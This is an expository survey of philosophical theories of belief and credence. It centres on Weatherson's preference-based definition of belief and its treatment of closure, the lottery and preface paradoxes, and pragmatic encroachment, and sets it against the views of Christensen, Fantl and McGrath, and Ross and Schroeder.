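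If Omar treats his credences as fair prices, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the shop has bread. He will also sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it has bread or cake. He is now down 10 cents. If there is bread, the dollar he wins on one ticket covers the dollar he owes on the other. If there is only cake, he owes a dollar and wins nothing. If there is neither, neither ticket pays. He therefore loses at least 10 cents whatever the shop has. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

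Omar can easily avoid the loss by not betting, and Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees with critics that Dutch books are not a practical danger. Defenders of the argument say that the loss matters because it reveals an inconsistency. If credences are defined by preferences, the inconsistency is in Omar's preferences. Christensen thinks this misidentifies the problem. He imagines believers who have no preferences, as Eriksson and Hájek did eleven years later. If one of them thought bread more likely than bread or cake, something would clearly be wrong with her beliefs, and it would be implausible to say that the real problem is what she would prefer if she came to have preferences. Elliott's reply about the monk doesn't remove this difficulty, because it might show what her credences are but doesn't explain what is wrong with them.

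Christensen also argues against the definition itself. Functionalists define beliefs partly by their effects on other beliefs, and confidence that there is bread normally comes with at least as much confidence that there is bread or cake. Omar, however, is less confident that there is bread or cake than that there is bread. We have to allow for people like him, because there would be no point in telling people to obey the laws of probability if they couldn't break them. But if a credence can exist without the other credences that should accompany it, Christensen sees no reason why it can't also exist without the preferences that should.

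He keeps the Dutch book argument but changes what it is about. On his version, a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2 to 1, such as risking $200 to win $100. The person may still have good reasons to refuse, such as a dislike of risk. Christensen's point is that, other things being equal, she ought to regard the odds as fair. If her credences sanction a set of odds that guarantees a loss, something is wrong with the odds, and therefore with the credences. Preferences are then evidence of credences, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature. (Ramsey's own view changed as well. In 1929 Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, replaced his psychological reading of probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.)

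Christensen's version explains why Omar's credences are defective even if Omar never bets. Christensen does not claim that it is conclusive. Someone could object that two bets may each be fair alone but not fair together, just as two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous in combination.

In later work Christensen adds that credences do many things besides producing preferences. An athlete may perform badly because he has little confidence that he will succeed, and someone may do well at a party because she is confident that people will like her. Christensen asks why preferences should be the effect that defines credence. Elliott agrees that the other effects matter but gives them less weight. In his illustration, three roles have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a state needs a total of at least 4 to count as a credence. If producing preferences has a weight of 3, a state must produce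 preferences and fill at least one other role to qualify.

He chose these weights to make the point, so they can't settle the disagreement. His best argument for them is that preferences explain why it makes sense to measure confidence with numbers. One credence is twice another when a gamble on the first proposition is twice as far up the scale from nothing to the prize as a gamble on the second. The athlete's nerves provide no such measure. But the argument shows at most that preferences explain the numbers, and a person might be confident of something even if nothing made her confidence so precisely measurable.

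The monk is a problem for Weatherson's definition of belief whichever side is right about credence. Supposing that the mountain is K2 changes none of his preferences, because he has none. If the definition covered only his actual preferences, he would count as believing both that the mountain is K2 and that it is Everest.

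## Belief as preferences that supposing p leaves unchanged

Most people are like the Zen monk about most things. For example, they have many beliefs about ancient history and distant galaxies that don't affect any of their preferences. Weatherson added a special clause to his 2005 definition to cover these beliefs, and the rest of the definition covers beliefs that people act on, such as Nadia's belief that the shop is open.

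### The definition

Weatherson starts from the thought that if Nadia believes that the shop is open, her preferences should make sense, by her own lights, in a world where it is open. So if she prefers one option to another, she should still prefer it on the supposition that the shop is open. Weatherson turns this into a definition:

Bel(p) ↔ ∀A∀B∀q (A ≥q B ↔ A ≥p∧q B)

Bel(p) means that the person believes p. A and B are options, such as going to the shop and staying in, and "A ≥q B" means that she thinks A at least as good as B given q. A person believes p if and only if, for all options A and B and every proposition q, she thinks A at least as good as B given q exactly when she thinks so given both p and q. If q is trivially true, such as "either it is raining or it isn't", her preferences given q are just her preferences. So for her to believe p, supposing p must change neither her preferences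 nor the preferences she has on other suppositions.

Nadia's preference given q compares a world where q is true and she does A with a world where q is true and she does B. This can differ from the preference she would have if she learned q. Suppose her friends may have planned a surprise party at her flat tonight. Given that they have, she prefers going home to going to the cinema, because she would love the surprise. If she found out about the party, it would no longer be a surprise, and she might prefer the cinema.

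Suppose Nadia no longer doubts that the shop has bread, so the only question is whether it is open. Her credence that it is open is still 0.95, and the utilities are still 10 for bread, −2 for a wasted trip and 0 for staying in. Going then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−2) = 9.4. If she supposes that the shop is open, going has an expected utility of 10. Either way, she prefers going to staying in, so on this definition she believes that the shop is open.

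Now suppose that she has a train to catch and a wasted trip would make her miss it, an outcome with a utility of −300. Going has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−300) = −5.5, so she prefers to stay in. But on the supposition that the shop is open, going still has a utility of 10, and she prefers to go. The supposition changes her preference, so by the definition she does not believe that the shop is open. Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes can take away a belief, but the definition implies that they can.

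On this view, belief still requires enough confidence, but how much depends on what Nadia stands to gain and lose. If she would lose 300 on a wasted trip, she prefers going only when her credence that the shop is open is above 300/310, or about 0.968. This answers Stalnaker's complaint about arbitrary thresholds better than an appeal to vagueness does, because Nadia's preference changes when her credence passes 0.968.

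Weatherson calls the following pattern of argument Practical Modus Ponens and thinks it is invalid: the shop is open; given that it is open, going is better than staying in; so going is better than staying in. If the shop happens to be open, both premises are true, but when the trip is risky and Nadia's credence is only 0.95, she should still stay in. The second premise is about what is best supposing that the shop is open, which may not be best for someone who has to allow for its being closed. By Weatherson's definition, though, a person who believes that the shop is open can ignore this difference, because supposing that it is open doesn't change her preferences.

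### Which options count

If A and B can be any options, the definition implies that almost nobody believes anything that could have been false. Weatherson gives the example of his belief that a statue won't wave back if he waves at it. Quantum physics allows a tiny chance that the particles in its arm will all happen to move the right way, and he imagines a bet in which he gets to live forever in paradise if the statue waves back and loses a penny if it doesn't. He would take the bet, since he would risk only a penny for such a good prize. But on the supposition that the statue won't wave, he would be certain to lose a penny, so he would decline. Supposing that the statue won't wave changes his preference, and by the definition he does not believe that it won't.

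Anyone could construct a bet like this for nearly any belief by offering a large enough prize if the belief is false. Weatherson's solution is to count only options that are both live, meaning that the person really could take them, and salient, meaning that she takes them seriously in deliberation. An option can meet one condition without the other. Weatherson could bet thousands of dollars on a gambling site from his phone, so that option is live, but it isn't usually salient, because he knows it is a bad idea and doesn't consider it every time he makes a decision. If he daydreams about playing centre field for the Boston Red Sox, that option may be salient, but it isn't live.

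Nobody is offering Weatherson paradise, so the statue bet is not a live option and he can believe that the statue won't wave. The restriction also explains why Nadia still believes that the shop is open if she could ring it but never thinks of doing so, since ringing is then a live option but not a salient one.

The relevant options are the believer's own. If a friend discussing Nadia's beliefs faces a dangerous gamble on whether the shop is open, that gamble doesn't affect what Nadia believes. Nor does an option become salient just because she ought to consider it, so a careless person who never thinks about what could go wrong will keep many beliefs that a careful person in the same position would lose. Weatherson accepts this because he is defining what people do believe, and he treats what they should believe as a separate question.

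Measuring someone's credence can therefore change what she believes. Suppose a researcher tries to measure Nadia's credence by offering her either 98 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the shop is open. If her utilities for such small amounts are proportional to the money, the ticket is worth 95 cents to her, so she prefers the 98 cents. On the supposition that the shop is open, she prefers the ticket. The offer therefore takes away her belief that the shop is open, although neither her confidence nor anything about her trip has changed. Weatherson notes this about a similar case and accepts it. It means that someone who believes something can't be considering most of the bets that decision theorists use to define her credence in it, though this isn't a contradiction.

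### Which suppositions count

Weatherson restricts q as well as A and B. He calls a proposition relevant if the person is disposed to take seriously whether it is true, and if supposing it or its negation would change some of her preferences among live, salient options. The first condition rules out wild hypotheses. If space aliens were about to kill everyone writing an epistemology paper, Weatherson would want to stop writing his, but he doesn't take that possibility seriously.

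A proposition is salient if the person is currently considering whether it is true. A proposition is active relative to p if it is consistent with p and is relevant, salient, or a conjunction of propositions that are each relevant or salient. The definition covers only propositions q that are active relative to p. Weatherson requires consistency because it is hard to make sense of what someone would prefer given a contradiction.

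The definition includes q because comparing Nadia's preferences only with and without p can miss a risk that matters to her. Suppose that a wasted trip usually has a utility of −2 for Nadia, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that her train will leave early today, which would make it −300. If this chance is independent of whether the shop is open, going has an expected utility of 9.5 + 0.05 × (0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−300)) = 7.91. She prefers going, both overall and on the supposition that the shop is open. But given that the train is early, she prefers to stay in, and also supposing that the shop is open changes her preference to going. So she doesn't believe that the shop is open if she takes the possibility of an early train seriously, but she does if she takes it for granted that the train will leave on time.

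Another case, from Weatherson in 2024, shows what would go wrong without q. Margit has read two historical claims in the same reliable but fallible book and is equally confident of both. She will win $50 if the claim she picks is true, so she doesn't mind which she picks. If she supposes one of the claims, she prefers to pick that one, so she doesn't believe either claim. But if she supposes both, she is certain to win, so she again doesn't mind which she picks. If the definition covered only the preferences she has without supposing anything, she would believe the conjunction without believing either claim, which is absurd. Including q avoids this. Given the first claim, she prefers to pick it, and supposing the conjunction as well removes that preference, so she does not believe the conjunction. Weatherson has since given up this solution as artificial, because Margit may never have asked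 herself what she would prefer on such suppositions.

### Caesar's breakfast

The restrictions don't help with beliefs that have no bearing on what a person does. Weatherson believes that Julius Caesar had breakfast on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. Supposing that Caesar had breakfast changes none of Weatherson's preferences, and neither does supposing that he didn't, so the definition implies that Weatherson believes both. It implies the same about the monk for every proposition and its negation.

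Something similar can happen when a proposition does matter. If a wasted trip has a value of only −2, Nadia prefers going to the shop even if her credence that it is open is just 0.2, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4. Supposing that it is open leaves this preference unchanged, so on this definition she would believe that the shop is open while thinking it four times as likely to be closed.

To deal with these cases, Weatherson adds believing and not believing to the list of options. He calls a proposition eligible for belief if supposing it leaves a person's preferences among her ordinary live, salient options unchanged, including her preferences given active suppositions. He then stipulates that she prefers believing a proposition to not believing it if and only if it is eligible and her credence in it is greater than 1/2. The same rule applies on any supposition, using her conditional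 credences. To believe p, supposing p must not change any of her preferences, including those about believing p itself and about believing any relevant or salient proposition.

So nobody believes anything to which they give a credence of 1/2 or less. If Weatherson supposes that Caesar had no breakfast, his credence in that claim is 1, so he prefers believing it. Without the supposition, his credence is well below 1/2 and he prefers not to believe it. The supposition changes his preference, so he does not believe that Caesar had no breakfast. The monk believes that the mountain is Everest and does not believe that it is K2, at least if he can have this sort of preference.

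Weatherson anticipates the objection that a person might be confident that she is a great philosopher but prefer not to believe it, because believing it would be immodest. He replies that being confident of it would be just as immodest, so her credence should already reflect any such consideration. Other objections are that believing is not an action and that people can't choose what to believe. Weatherson grants that believing isn't an ordinary action and, for the sake of argument, that beliefs are involuntary. He says that he is adding to the original theory, not drawing out what it already implied. Functionalists often attribute states to people because they could hardly count as having minds without them, and he regards a preference for believing what is more likely than not as one such state.

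This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives preference very little role. The monk's "preference" for believing that the mountain is Everest is just his having a credence above 1/2. For beliefs with no practical use, the theory is close to a threshold view with a low threshold. Someone who is 51% confident that Caesar ate figs may count as believing it, although she has hardly ruled out that he ate something else. Weatherson later conceded that the clause had fixed only a special case of the problem.

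### Combining beliefs

Weatherson could have simply added "and her credence in p is greater than 1/2" to the definition, but he says that his version is more systematic and does more. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that Caesar ate figs that morning and 0.7 that his horse was brown, and she treats these claims as independent. She is considering each claim and their conjunction, and none of the three affects anything she does. With the simpler clause, she would believe each claim but not their conjunction, since her credence in the conjunction is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

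On Weatherson's version, she believes neither claim. Her credence in the conjunction is 0.49, so she prefers not to believe it. But if she supposes that Caesar ate figs, her credence in the conjunction rises to 0.7, which is her credence that the horse was brown, and she prefers to believe it. Supposing that Caesar ate figs changes one of her preferences, so she doesn't believe that he did. For the same reason, she doesn't believe that the horse was brown. If her credence in each claim had been 0.8, her credence in the conjunction would have been 0.64, and she could have believed all three propositions.

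Weatherson proves that if p, q and their conjunction are all salient, and a person with coherent credences believes p and believes q, then she also believes p∧q. Philosophers call principles of this kind closure principles, because a person's beliefs are closed under an operation such as conjunction if applying it to things she believes always yields something she believes.

The proof begins by showing that p∧q is eligible for belief. Let s be any active supposition consistent with p∧q. Because she believes q, moving from s to "q and s" changes none of her preferences. Since q is salient, "q and s" is also an active supposition. Because she believes p, moving from "q and s" to "p and q and s" changes nothing either. So supposing p∧q changes none of the preferences she has given s, and s could have been any active supposition. It remains to show that she prefers believing the conjunction to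 not believing it:

1. She believes q, so she prefers believing q to not believing it.
2. She believes p, so she has the same preference on the supposition that p.
3. Her conditional credence Pr(q | p) is therefore greater than 1/2.
4. On the supposition that p, the conjunction p∧q is true exactly when q is, so Pr(p∧q | p) is also greater than 1/2.
5. So on the supposition that p, she prefers believing p∧q to not believing it.
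6. Since she believes p, supposing it changes none of her preferences, so she must already prefer believing p∧q without the supposition.

Nadia can plan her errands more easily on this definition than on the threshold view. If she believes that the pharmacy is open, believes that the library is open, and is considering whether both are, then she believes that both are open, without needing to check the joint probability. If supposing that both are open would change which plan she prefers, then she lacked at least one of those beliefs to begin with.

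The theory also deals with the lottery paradox. Suppose someone is wondering whether the first 500 of 1,000 tickets will all lose. Her credence that they will is exactly 1/2, so she prefers not to believe it. If she supposes that ticket 1 will lose, her credence rises to 500/999, just over 1/2, and she prefers to believe that all 500 will lose. Because the supposition changes her preference, she does not believe that ticket 1 will lose, though she is 99.9% confident that it will. If she were thinking only about ticket 1, and had no reason to buy or sell it, she could believe that it will lose.

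The theorem covers only propositions the person is considering. A coherent person can fail to believe what follows from her beliefs, and can even have inconsistent beliefs, if she isn't considering all of the propositions involved. Weatherson defends this restriction. Stalnaker's complaint was about agreeing to an argument's premises while objecting to its conclusion. People can only agree or object to propositions they have in mind, so the complaint doesn't apply to consequences they have never thought about.

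Weatherson compares inconsistent beliefs to a dirty bathroom, which needs cleaning, though it may be right to finish writing a paper first. He also borrows Gilbert Ryle's contrast between the hard work of building a path and the ease of walking along it afterwards. Working out an argument takes effort, but moving from its premises to its conclusion is then easy, and there is no point in working out arguments that nobody needs to use. Harman similarly held that a person has a reason to believe something if she recognises that it follows from what she already believes.

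Weatherson admits that this defence is not conclusive and depends partly on the lack of a good rival with a stronger closure principle. He discusses Mark Kaplan's rival view, on which someone believes p if she would prefer asserting p to asserting its negation or neither, were her only aim to assert the truth about p. Weatherson objects that he then couldn't believe that he would like a beer, because he wouldn't want one if his only aim were to assert the truth. Kaplan's view also implies that a person can coherently believe something she considers very improbable, which Weatherson regards as a refutation.

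### The preface paradox

Some philosophers think that even the restricted closure principle is too strong. They appeal to the preface paradox, which Makinson first stated in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author who believes every claim in her book but expects an error somewhere has beliefs that can't all be true, yet she seems rational.

David Christensen developed this into an objection to the idea that rational beliefs must be consistent and closed under deduction. Talbott (2005) recounts one of Christensen's examples in a review of his book *Putting Logic in its Place*, published under the same title. Professor X, a historian, believes every claim in his new book. He also believes that every earlier book in his field contained several errors, that Professors Y and Z are more careful than he is, and that reviewers will find errors in their new books. If his beliefs were closed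 under conjunction, he would have to believe that his own book has no errors. Christensen then adds a large cash prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year. X would have to expect to win it, and might turn down a good deal on a used car because he believes he will soon be able to afford his dream car.

Ordinary authors are not counterexamples to Weatherson's principle. X isn't considering each of the thousands of claims in his book while he is thinking about the car, so the theory allows him to believe each claim and still not expect to win. For a counterexample, Christensen needs an author who has every claim in mind and believes each one, while also believing that at least one is false.

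Weatherson doubts that authors believe everything they write. He compares a historian to a detective who, when asked for her best guess about a crime, says "If I had to guess, I'd say..." and tells a long story in which the butler did it. The detective doesn't need to believe the story. If she believed it, she would have no reason to investigate other suspects, and she couldn't later learn that the butler did it, because people can't learn what they already believe. Weatherson, following Ishani Maitra, thinks that scholarly writing has an unspoken "If I had to guess, I'd say..." in front of it. He points out that travel guide writers, who should believe what they write, seem less likely to include modest prefaces.

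An obvious objection is that historians don't qualify their sentences, and people describe them as believing what they write. Weatherson replies that the detective doesn't qualify most of her sentences either, and people would happily say "She thinks it was the butler". Timothy Williamson raises a harder objection. It sounds wrong to say "The butler did it, but I don't believe that he did", and an obvious explanation is that speakers must believe what they assert. But the detective couldn't say this in the middle of her story either, so Weatherson concludes there must be another explanation.

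The comparison works well for a historian's theory about why an empire fell, but less well for the date of a battle, which she has looked up and would state without hesitation to anyone who asked. When a writer admits in a preface that her book probably contains errors, she often means errors about facts like this. So a typical book probably contains many claims that its author does believe, and Weatherson needs a different response for those.

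Weatherson also argues, following Simon Evnine, that real authors don't have contradictory beliefs about their books, because they don't know exactly what is in them. Suppose Weatherson believes that the stands at Fenway Park, the Boston baseball ground, are green, and also believes that whatever Manny just said is false. Manny just said that the stands are green. Weatherson's beliefs can't both be true, but he hasn't contradicted himself, because he doesn't know what Manny said. An author who believes that something in her book is false is in much the same position. Christensen answers that people's inability to hold a whole book in mind is only a superficial limitation. He thinks it would be just as wrong to require authors without this limitation to believe that their books were free of errors.

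Weatherson agrees that they shouldn't believe this. An author who has the whole book in mind, and doesn't believe all of it, should regard at least some of its claims as only probably true instead of believing every one. Christensen and Foley object that people need a simple system of believing, disbelieving and withholding judgement, and can't attach a precise probability to everything. But Weatherson's suggestion doesn't require precise probabilities. It just adds "probably true" and "probably false" to "true", "false" and "not sure", which is not much harder to use. Christensen therefore has to treat our inability to keep a book in mind as a superficial limitation and our difficulty in using five categories instead of three as a deep one, a combination Weatherson finds absurd.

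This is a good reply to the example of a long book, but Christensen also applies his argument to ordinary memories. Everyone should expect some of their memories to be mistaken, and a person who always insisted that other people's memories were at fault would be insufferable. Memories are not scholarly guesses, so the comparison with the detective doesn't help. Weatherson can usually reply that people aren't considering all their memories at once, but some sets of memories are small enough to consider together.

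Suppose Nadia writes down seven friends' birthdays. She is 90% sure of each, treats them as independent, and wonders whether the whole list is right. Her credence in the whole list is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If she supposes that one of the birthdays is right, it rises to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. By Weatherson's definition, she doesn't believe that any of the seven is right. It may be natural to say that she only thinks each birthday is probably right. But if she is 99% sure of each entry in a list of seventy, her credence in the whole list is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.495, and she again believes none of the entries if she has them all in mind. It is much less natural to say that she doesn't believe any of these.

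Weatherson could insist that nobody can consider seventy birthdays at once. His reply therefore works best for short lists of things that people are not very sure of and for long lists that they can't keep in mind, and it is weakest for lists in between.

Christensen thinks that ideally rational people have credences that obey the laws of probability, but Talbott argues that human fallibility is a problem for this ideal too. Psychologists have found that even people trained in statistics break these laws in simple cases. A psychologist who accepted this evidence but insisted that his own credences were perfectly coherent would be as conceited as an author who claimed to have written a perfect book. If Christensen can still keep coherence as an ideal, it is unclear why a defender of closure can't keep closure as one.

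The paradox also supports the threshold view less than it seems to. Weatherson argued in 2024 that even if the paradox shows that a rational person can believe two claims and knowingly not believe their conjunction, the threshold view implies that this is common, as in the example of the pharmacy and the library. An argument about unusual authors doesn't show that this happens whenever people plan a morning's errands.

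The main problem with Weatherson's position is how many beliefs it takes away. Hong (2023), in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, accepts a similar consequence for knowledge, arguing that the most plausible way to keep closure is to say that people do not know much in any given context, though most of what we say about who knows what can still be true. Weatherson's definition has a particularly severe version of this problem because it removes every belief on Nadia's list, even though giving up one birthday would have been enough to raise her credence in the rest above 1/2.

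Weatherson still defends his replies to the preface paradox, but he came to reject this feature of the definition because of a smaller example. Morten can win $50 by picking a true sentence, either "two plus two equals four" or a conjunction of two historical claims for which he has excellent evidence. He prefers the arithmetic, and supposing either historical claim alone doesn't change that. But given one of them, supposing the other makes the conjunction certain, and he no longer has a reason to prefer the arithmetic. The 2005 definition therefore implies that he believes neither claim, and so knows neither. Weatherson now calls this "overkill", because Morten should lose only one piece of knowledge. He thinks it is usually indeterminate which one is lost in cases like this. If the same is true of belief, Nadia could keep six of her seven beliefs about birthdays, with no fact of the matter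 about which one she has lost.

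## Whether raising the stakes can remove a belief

Morten learned nothing about history when he was offered the chance to win $50, but on the 2005 definition the offer removed two of his historical beliefs. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because what a person believes is supposed to depend on her evidence. Weatherson proposed the definition partly to explain some cases where stakes seem to affect what people are justified in believing.

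### Fantl and McGrath's principle

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath presented two of these cases in 2002, and Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) retell them in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*. In one, a traveller going from Boston to Providence on holiday asks a man on the platform whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. He says it does, and that someone told him so when he bought his ticket. She doesn't much care. In the other, her career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly, and she overhears a similar conversation about a train that leaves in fifteen minutes. Many people think she is justified in believing the train stops at Foxboro in the first case but not in the second, although her evidence is much the same.

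Fantl and McGrath explain this with the principle that a person is justified in believing p only if it is rational for her to prefer as if p. To prefer as if p is to have the preferences that would be rational supposing that p is true. Supposing that the train stops at Foxboro, the traveller whose career is at stake should just get on. But the man might be wrong, so it is rational for her to prefer asking a guard first. By the principle, she isn't justified in believing that the train stops there. Philosophers call this pragmatic encroachment, meaning that practical matters affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge.

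*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) describes a puzzle that this creates. Most philosophers think that only evidence should affect how confident a person is. If the traveller should be 95% confident in both cases, it is odd for the stakes to affect whether she may hold the belief.

Weatherson answered in 2005 that the stakes affect what counts as believing. The traveller's credence of 0.95 is justified in both cases. When she is on holiday, it amounts to a belief, as Nadia's did when a wasted trip would have mattered little to her. When her career is at stake, the same credence is not a belief, so she has no belief to justify.

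Fantl and McGrath's principle then follows. If someone believes p on the 2005 definition, her preferences are the same whether or not she supposes p. So if her credences are justified and her preferences fit them, it is rational for her to prefer as if p. The theory of justification needs only an account of which credences the evidence supports, with no reference to stakes. For this reason Ganson, in *Great Expectations*, describes Weatherson's 2005 paper as a critique of pragmatic encroachment.

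This is a neat solution for people whose preferences respond to the stakes. But a traveller might board the train without hesitating even though her career depends on whether it stops at Foxboro. If her preferences fit her credences, she must be too confident that it does, and we can blame her credence. Or she might be exactly as confident as she should be and fail to take the risk into account. The main example in Weatherson's 2024 book is about someone who may have made this mistake.

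### The Red-Blue game

Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, gives these rules for what he calls the Red-Blue game:

1. The player sees two sentences on a board, one in red and one in blue.
2. She picks a colour and says whether the sentence in that colour is true or false.
3. She wins $50 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong.

The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four", and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415". The player, Anisa, read the battle's date last night in a reliable history book. She reasons that since the battle was in 1415, saying the blue sentence is true will pay as well as any other choice. She says so and wins.

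Weatherson thinks this choice, which he calls Blue-True, is irrational. Books and memories are sometimes wrong, so Anisa risked being wrong for no reward. If she ought to be 98% confident of the date, Blue-True is worth $49 on average, while calling the red sentence true is worth $50.

The game is meant to show that Anisa knew the date last night but doesn't know it while she is playing. Weatherson has no clear intuition about whether she knows it. He argues by elimination, sorting the possible theories into four families:

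| Family | Did Anisa know the date last night? | Is Blue-True rational? | Does she know the date while playing? | What is hard to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | – | – | Reading a reliable book did not give her knowledge |
| Epistemicist | Yes | Yes | Yes | A pointless risk can be rational |
| Pragmatist | Yes | No | No | Offering a bet can take knowledge away |
| Orthodox | Yes | No | Yes | It can be irrational to do what one knows will turn out best |

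Every theory has to give one of these sets of answers, so something surprising must be true. Weatherson is a pragmatist and thinks that most philosophers who write about such cases are orthodox. (In an earlier paper, Weatherson argues for a weaker conclusion, that either scepticism is true or knowledge depends on the knower's interests.)

One of his arguments against the orthodox view is about Chamari, who has also read about Agincourt. A supernatural visitor offers her a bet. If the battle was in 1415, a baby will feel one second of pure joy, and if it wasn't, all of humanity will suffer forever. Chamari sensibly declines. On the orthodox view, she still knows when the battle was, so if someone asks, she can say that it was in 1415. If they ask why she declined, she will say that it might not have been in 1415. Saying both sounds incoherent. An orthodox philosopher could reply that knowing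 the date does not entitle her to state it when so much is at stake. Weatherson objects that the point of knowledge is then unclear.

Anisa could win only $50, so the danger to her knowledge can't come from high stakes. Friedman (2026), in *how do interests matter?*, a draft commentary on Weatherson's book, sets out what matters instead. Suppose that a risky option does better than a safe one by G if p is true and worse by L if p is false. The risky option has the higher expected utility only if

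Pr(p) / (1 − Pr(p)) > L / G

Multiplying both L and G by a thousand makes no difference, because only the ratio of loss to gain matters. When Nadia had a train to catch, she needed odds of more than 30 to 1 that the shop was open, and hers were only 19 to 1. Anisa's G is zero because Blue-True can never pay more than picking the red sentence. No odds are good enough for her, and she should pick red whenever she is less sure of the blue sentence than of simple arithmetic. So if Weatherson is right, a person can lose knowledge of almost anything by playing this modest game.

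### Ross and Schroeder's objections

Ross and Schroeder accept, at least for the sake of argument, that raising the stakes can take away knowledge, but they deny that it removes belief in the way Weatherson's 2005 definition implies. According to their Stability principle, a fully rational person doesn't change her beliefs just because her credences or preferences change in ways that provide no evidence about what she believes.

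They imagine Sarah, who is choosing a sandwich from her fridge. She can see that the middle one is tuna, and her friend Hannah has told her that the right one is almond butter and the left one is peanut butter. Sarah likes almond butter best and peanut butter least. Peanut butter is 1 unit worse than tuna for her, and her credence in what Hannah said is 0.95. By the formula above, she should take the right sandwich only if she likes almond butter more than tuna by at least 1/19 of a unit. She then gradually comes to like tuna almost as much as almond butter. When the difference falls below 1/19, the 2005 definition implies that she no longer believes that the right sandwich is almond butter. It is very strange to say that she has lost a belief about what is in her fridge by growing fonder of tuna.

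Their better-known example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins a penny if she is right and dies if she is wrong. If dying would be a billion times as bad as winning a penny would be good, she should take the bet only if her credence is above about 0.999999999. Hers isn't quite that high, so she declines. On the 2005 definition, she therefore stops believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam as soon as she considers the bet.

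Ross and Schroeder also argue that the definition counts some people as believers when they aren't. In their example, a man called Renzi has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop on time. Another train costs $2, but there is a 50% chance that it won't stop where he needs it to, in which case he will have to pay a $5 fine. The second train would cost him $4.50 on average, so he should take the express.

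But Renzi also considers a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to pay the fare again. He works out the cost of each train in all four combinations of stopping or not stopping and accepting or rejecting. The average cost is $4.5002 for the other train and $3.0003 for the express, so he takes the express.

Supposing that the scanner will accept his ticket doesn't change which train Renzi prefers. If he has no other relevant choices to make, the 2005 definition implies that he believes it will. But at every step of his calculation, he included the possibility that it won't. Ross and Schroeder conclude that he treats the proposition as highly probable, not as true. This is a good objection, because the definition depends only on what Renzi prefers, and the difference between treating a proposition as highly probable and treating it as true is in how he reasons.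 Weatherson agrees with their conclusion and concedes that his theory at the time could not account for it.

### Belief as a default

Renzi's reasoning would become unmanageable if he applied it to everything. He would have to consider whether the fares had gone up, whether someone would rob him on the way, and so on, and the shop would close before he had finished. So people have to treat some uncertain propositions as true. For Ross and Schroeder, this means assessing their options just as they would if they supposed those propositions were true. People can't always decide first whether to treat a proposition as true, because that decision would also require reasoning, which would require another such decision, and so on. They must therefore have automatic dispositions to treat some propositions as true.

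Ross and Schroeder propose that believing p involves a default disposition to treat p as true in reasoning, which can give way when the bad consequences of being wrong are salient. They let it give way because someone whose disposition never could would dangerously bet her life on p for a penny. Stella has such a default disposition about steel, and on their account she still believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam when she declines that bet.

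They argue that this disposition can't just be a high credence. Imagine a man called Quirin who treats propositions as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but treats them as merely very probable when it is higher than that and still below 1. Suppose he believes something with a credence of 0.995. If belief were just sufficient credence, he would also believe it with a credence of 0.9999999, even though he would then have no disposition to treat it as true. The argument only requires that Quirin be possible, and he seems to be, although he is odd.

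The account also explains why rational beliefs should be stable. For Ross and Schroeder, the purpose of belief is to help people make good decisions without too much calculation. If Stella gave up her belief about steel whenever someone offered her a dangerous bet, she would have to form it again afterwards. It takes less effort to keep the belief and not rely on it while deciding about the bet.

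Ross and Schroeder explain how stakes can still affect knowledge by distinguishing having a belief from having it actively in mind. Suppose Sarah believes that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, and she is making lunch for her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy. If she were justified in actively believing this, it would be rational for her to treat it as true and give him the sandwich. It isn't rational, so she isn't justified in actively believing it. Ross and Schroeder think knowledge requires this justification, so she can keep her belief even though it no longer amounts to knowledge.

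People often believe something while also believing there is a small chance it is false. According to Ganson, Weng Hong Tang objects that such people would need one automatic disposition to ignore that chance and another to take it into account. Ross and Schroeder could perhaps reply that the two dispositions take effect in different circumstances, since they already hold that danger overrides the disposition to ignore the chance.

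Ganson also points out that physicists automatically treat some propositions as true even though they know them to be false, such as simplifying assumptions in calculations. A default disposition to treat a proposition as true is therefore not enough for belief. She thinks belief also requires a fairly high level of confidence.

### What Stella believes

Weatherson replies with six statements about Stella that cannot all be true:

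1. Stella believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.
2. She believes that if it is, taking the bet will win her a penny at no cost.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, and she considers whether taking the bet will win her a penny at no cost, she will believe that it will.
4. She would rather have a penny at no cost than nothing.
5. If she believes that taking the bet will win her a penny at no cost, and would rather have that than nothing, she will take the bet.
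6. She won't take the bet.

The example stipulates 2 and 4, and everyone agrees that 6 holds if Stella is rational, which leaves 1, 3 and 5. Weatherson rejects 1 and admits that this isn't very intuitive. Ross and Schroeder accept 1, so they must reject 3 or 5. Rejecting 3 would mean that Stella refuses to draw a very simple conclusion from two things she believes, and by their own account she should have a default disposition to draw it. Weatherson therefore thinks they have to reject 5. It would then be rational for Stella to refuse the bet even though she believes it will get her something she wants at no cost. He finds this much less plausible than the claim that she has stopped believing something about steel.

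Ross and Schroeder have a reasonable reply. On their account, a belief leads to action only when nothing overrides it, and the threat to Stella's life overrides this one. Statement 5 is then false because someone can have a disposition without acting on it every time. But this makes her belief useless for explaining why she refuses the bet. To explain that, we have to say that she is treating it as merely very probable that steel is stronger.

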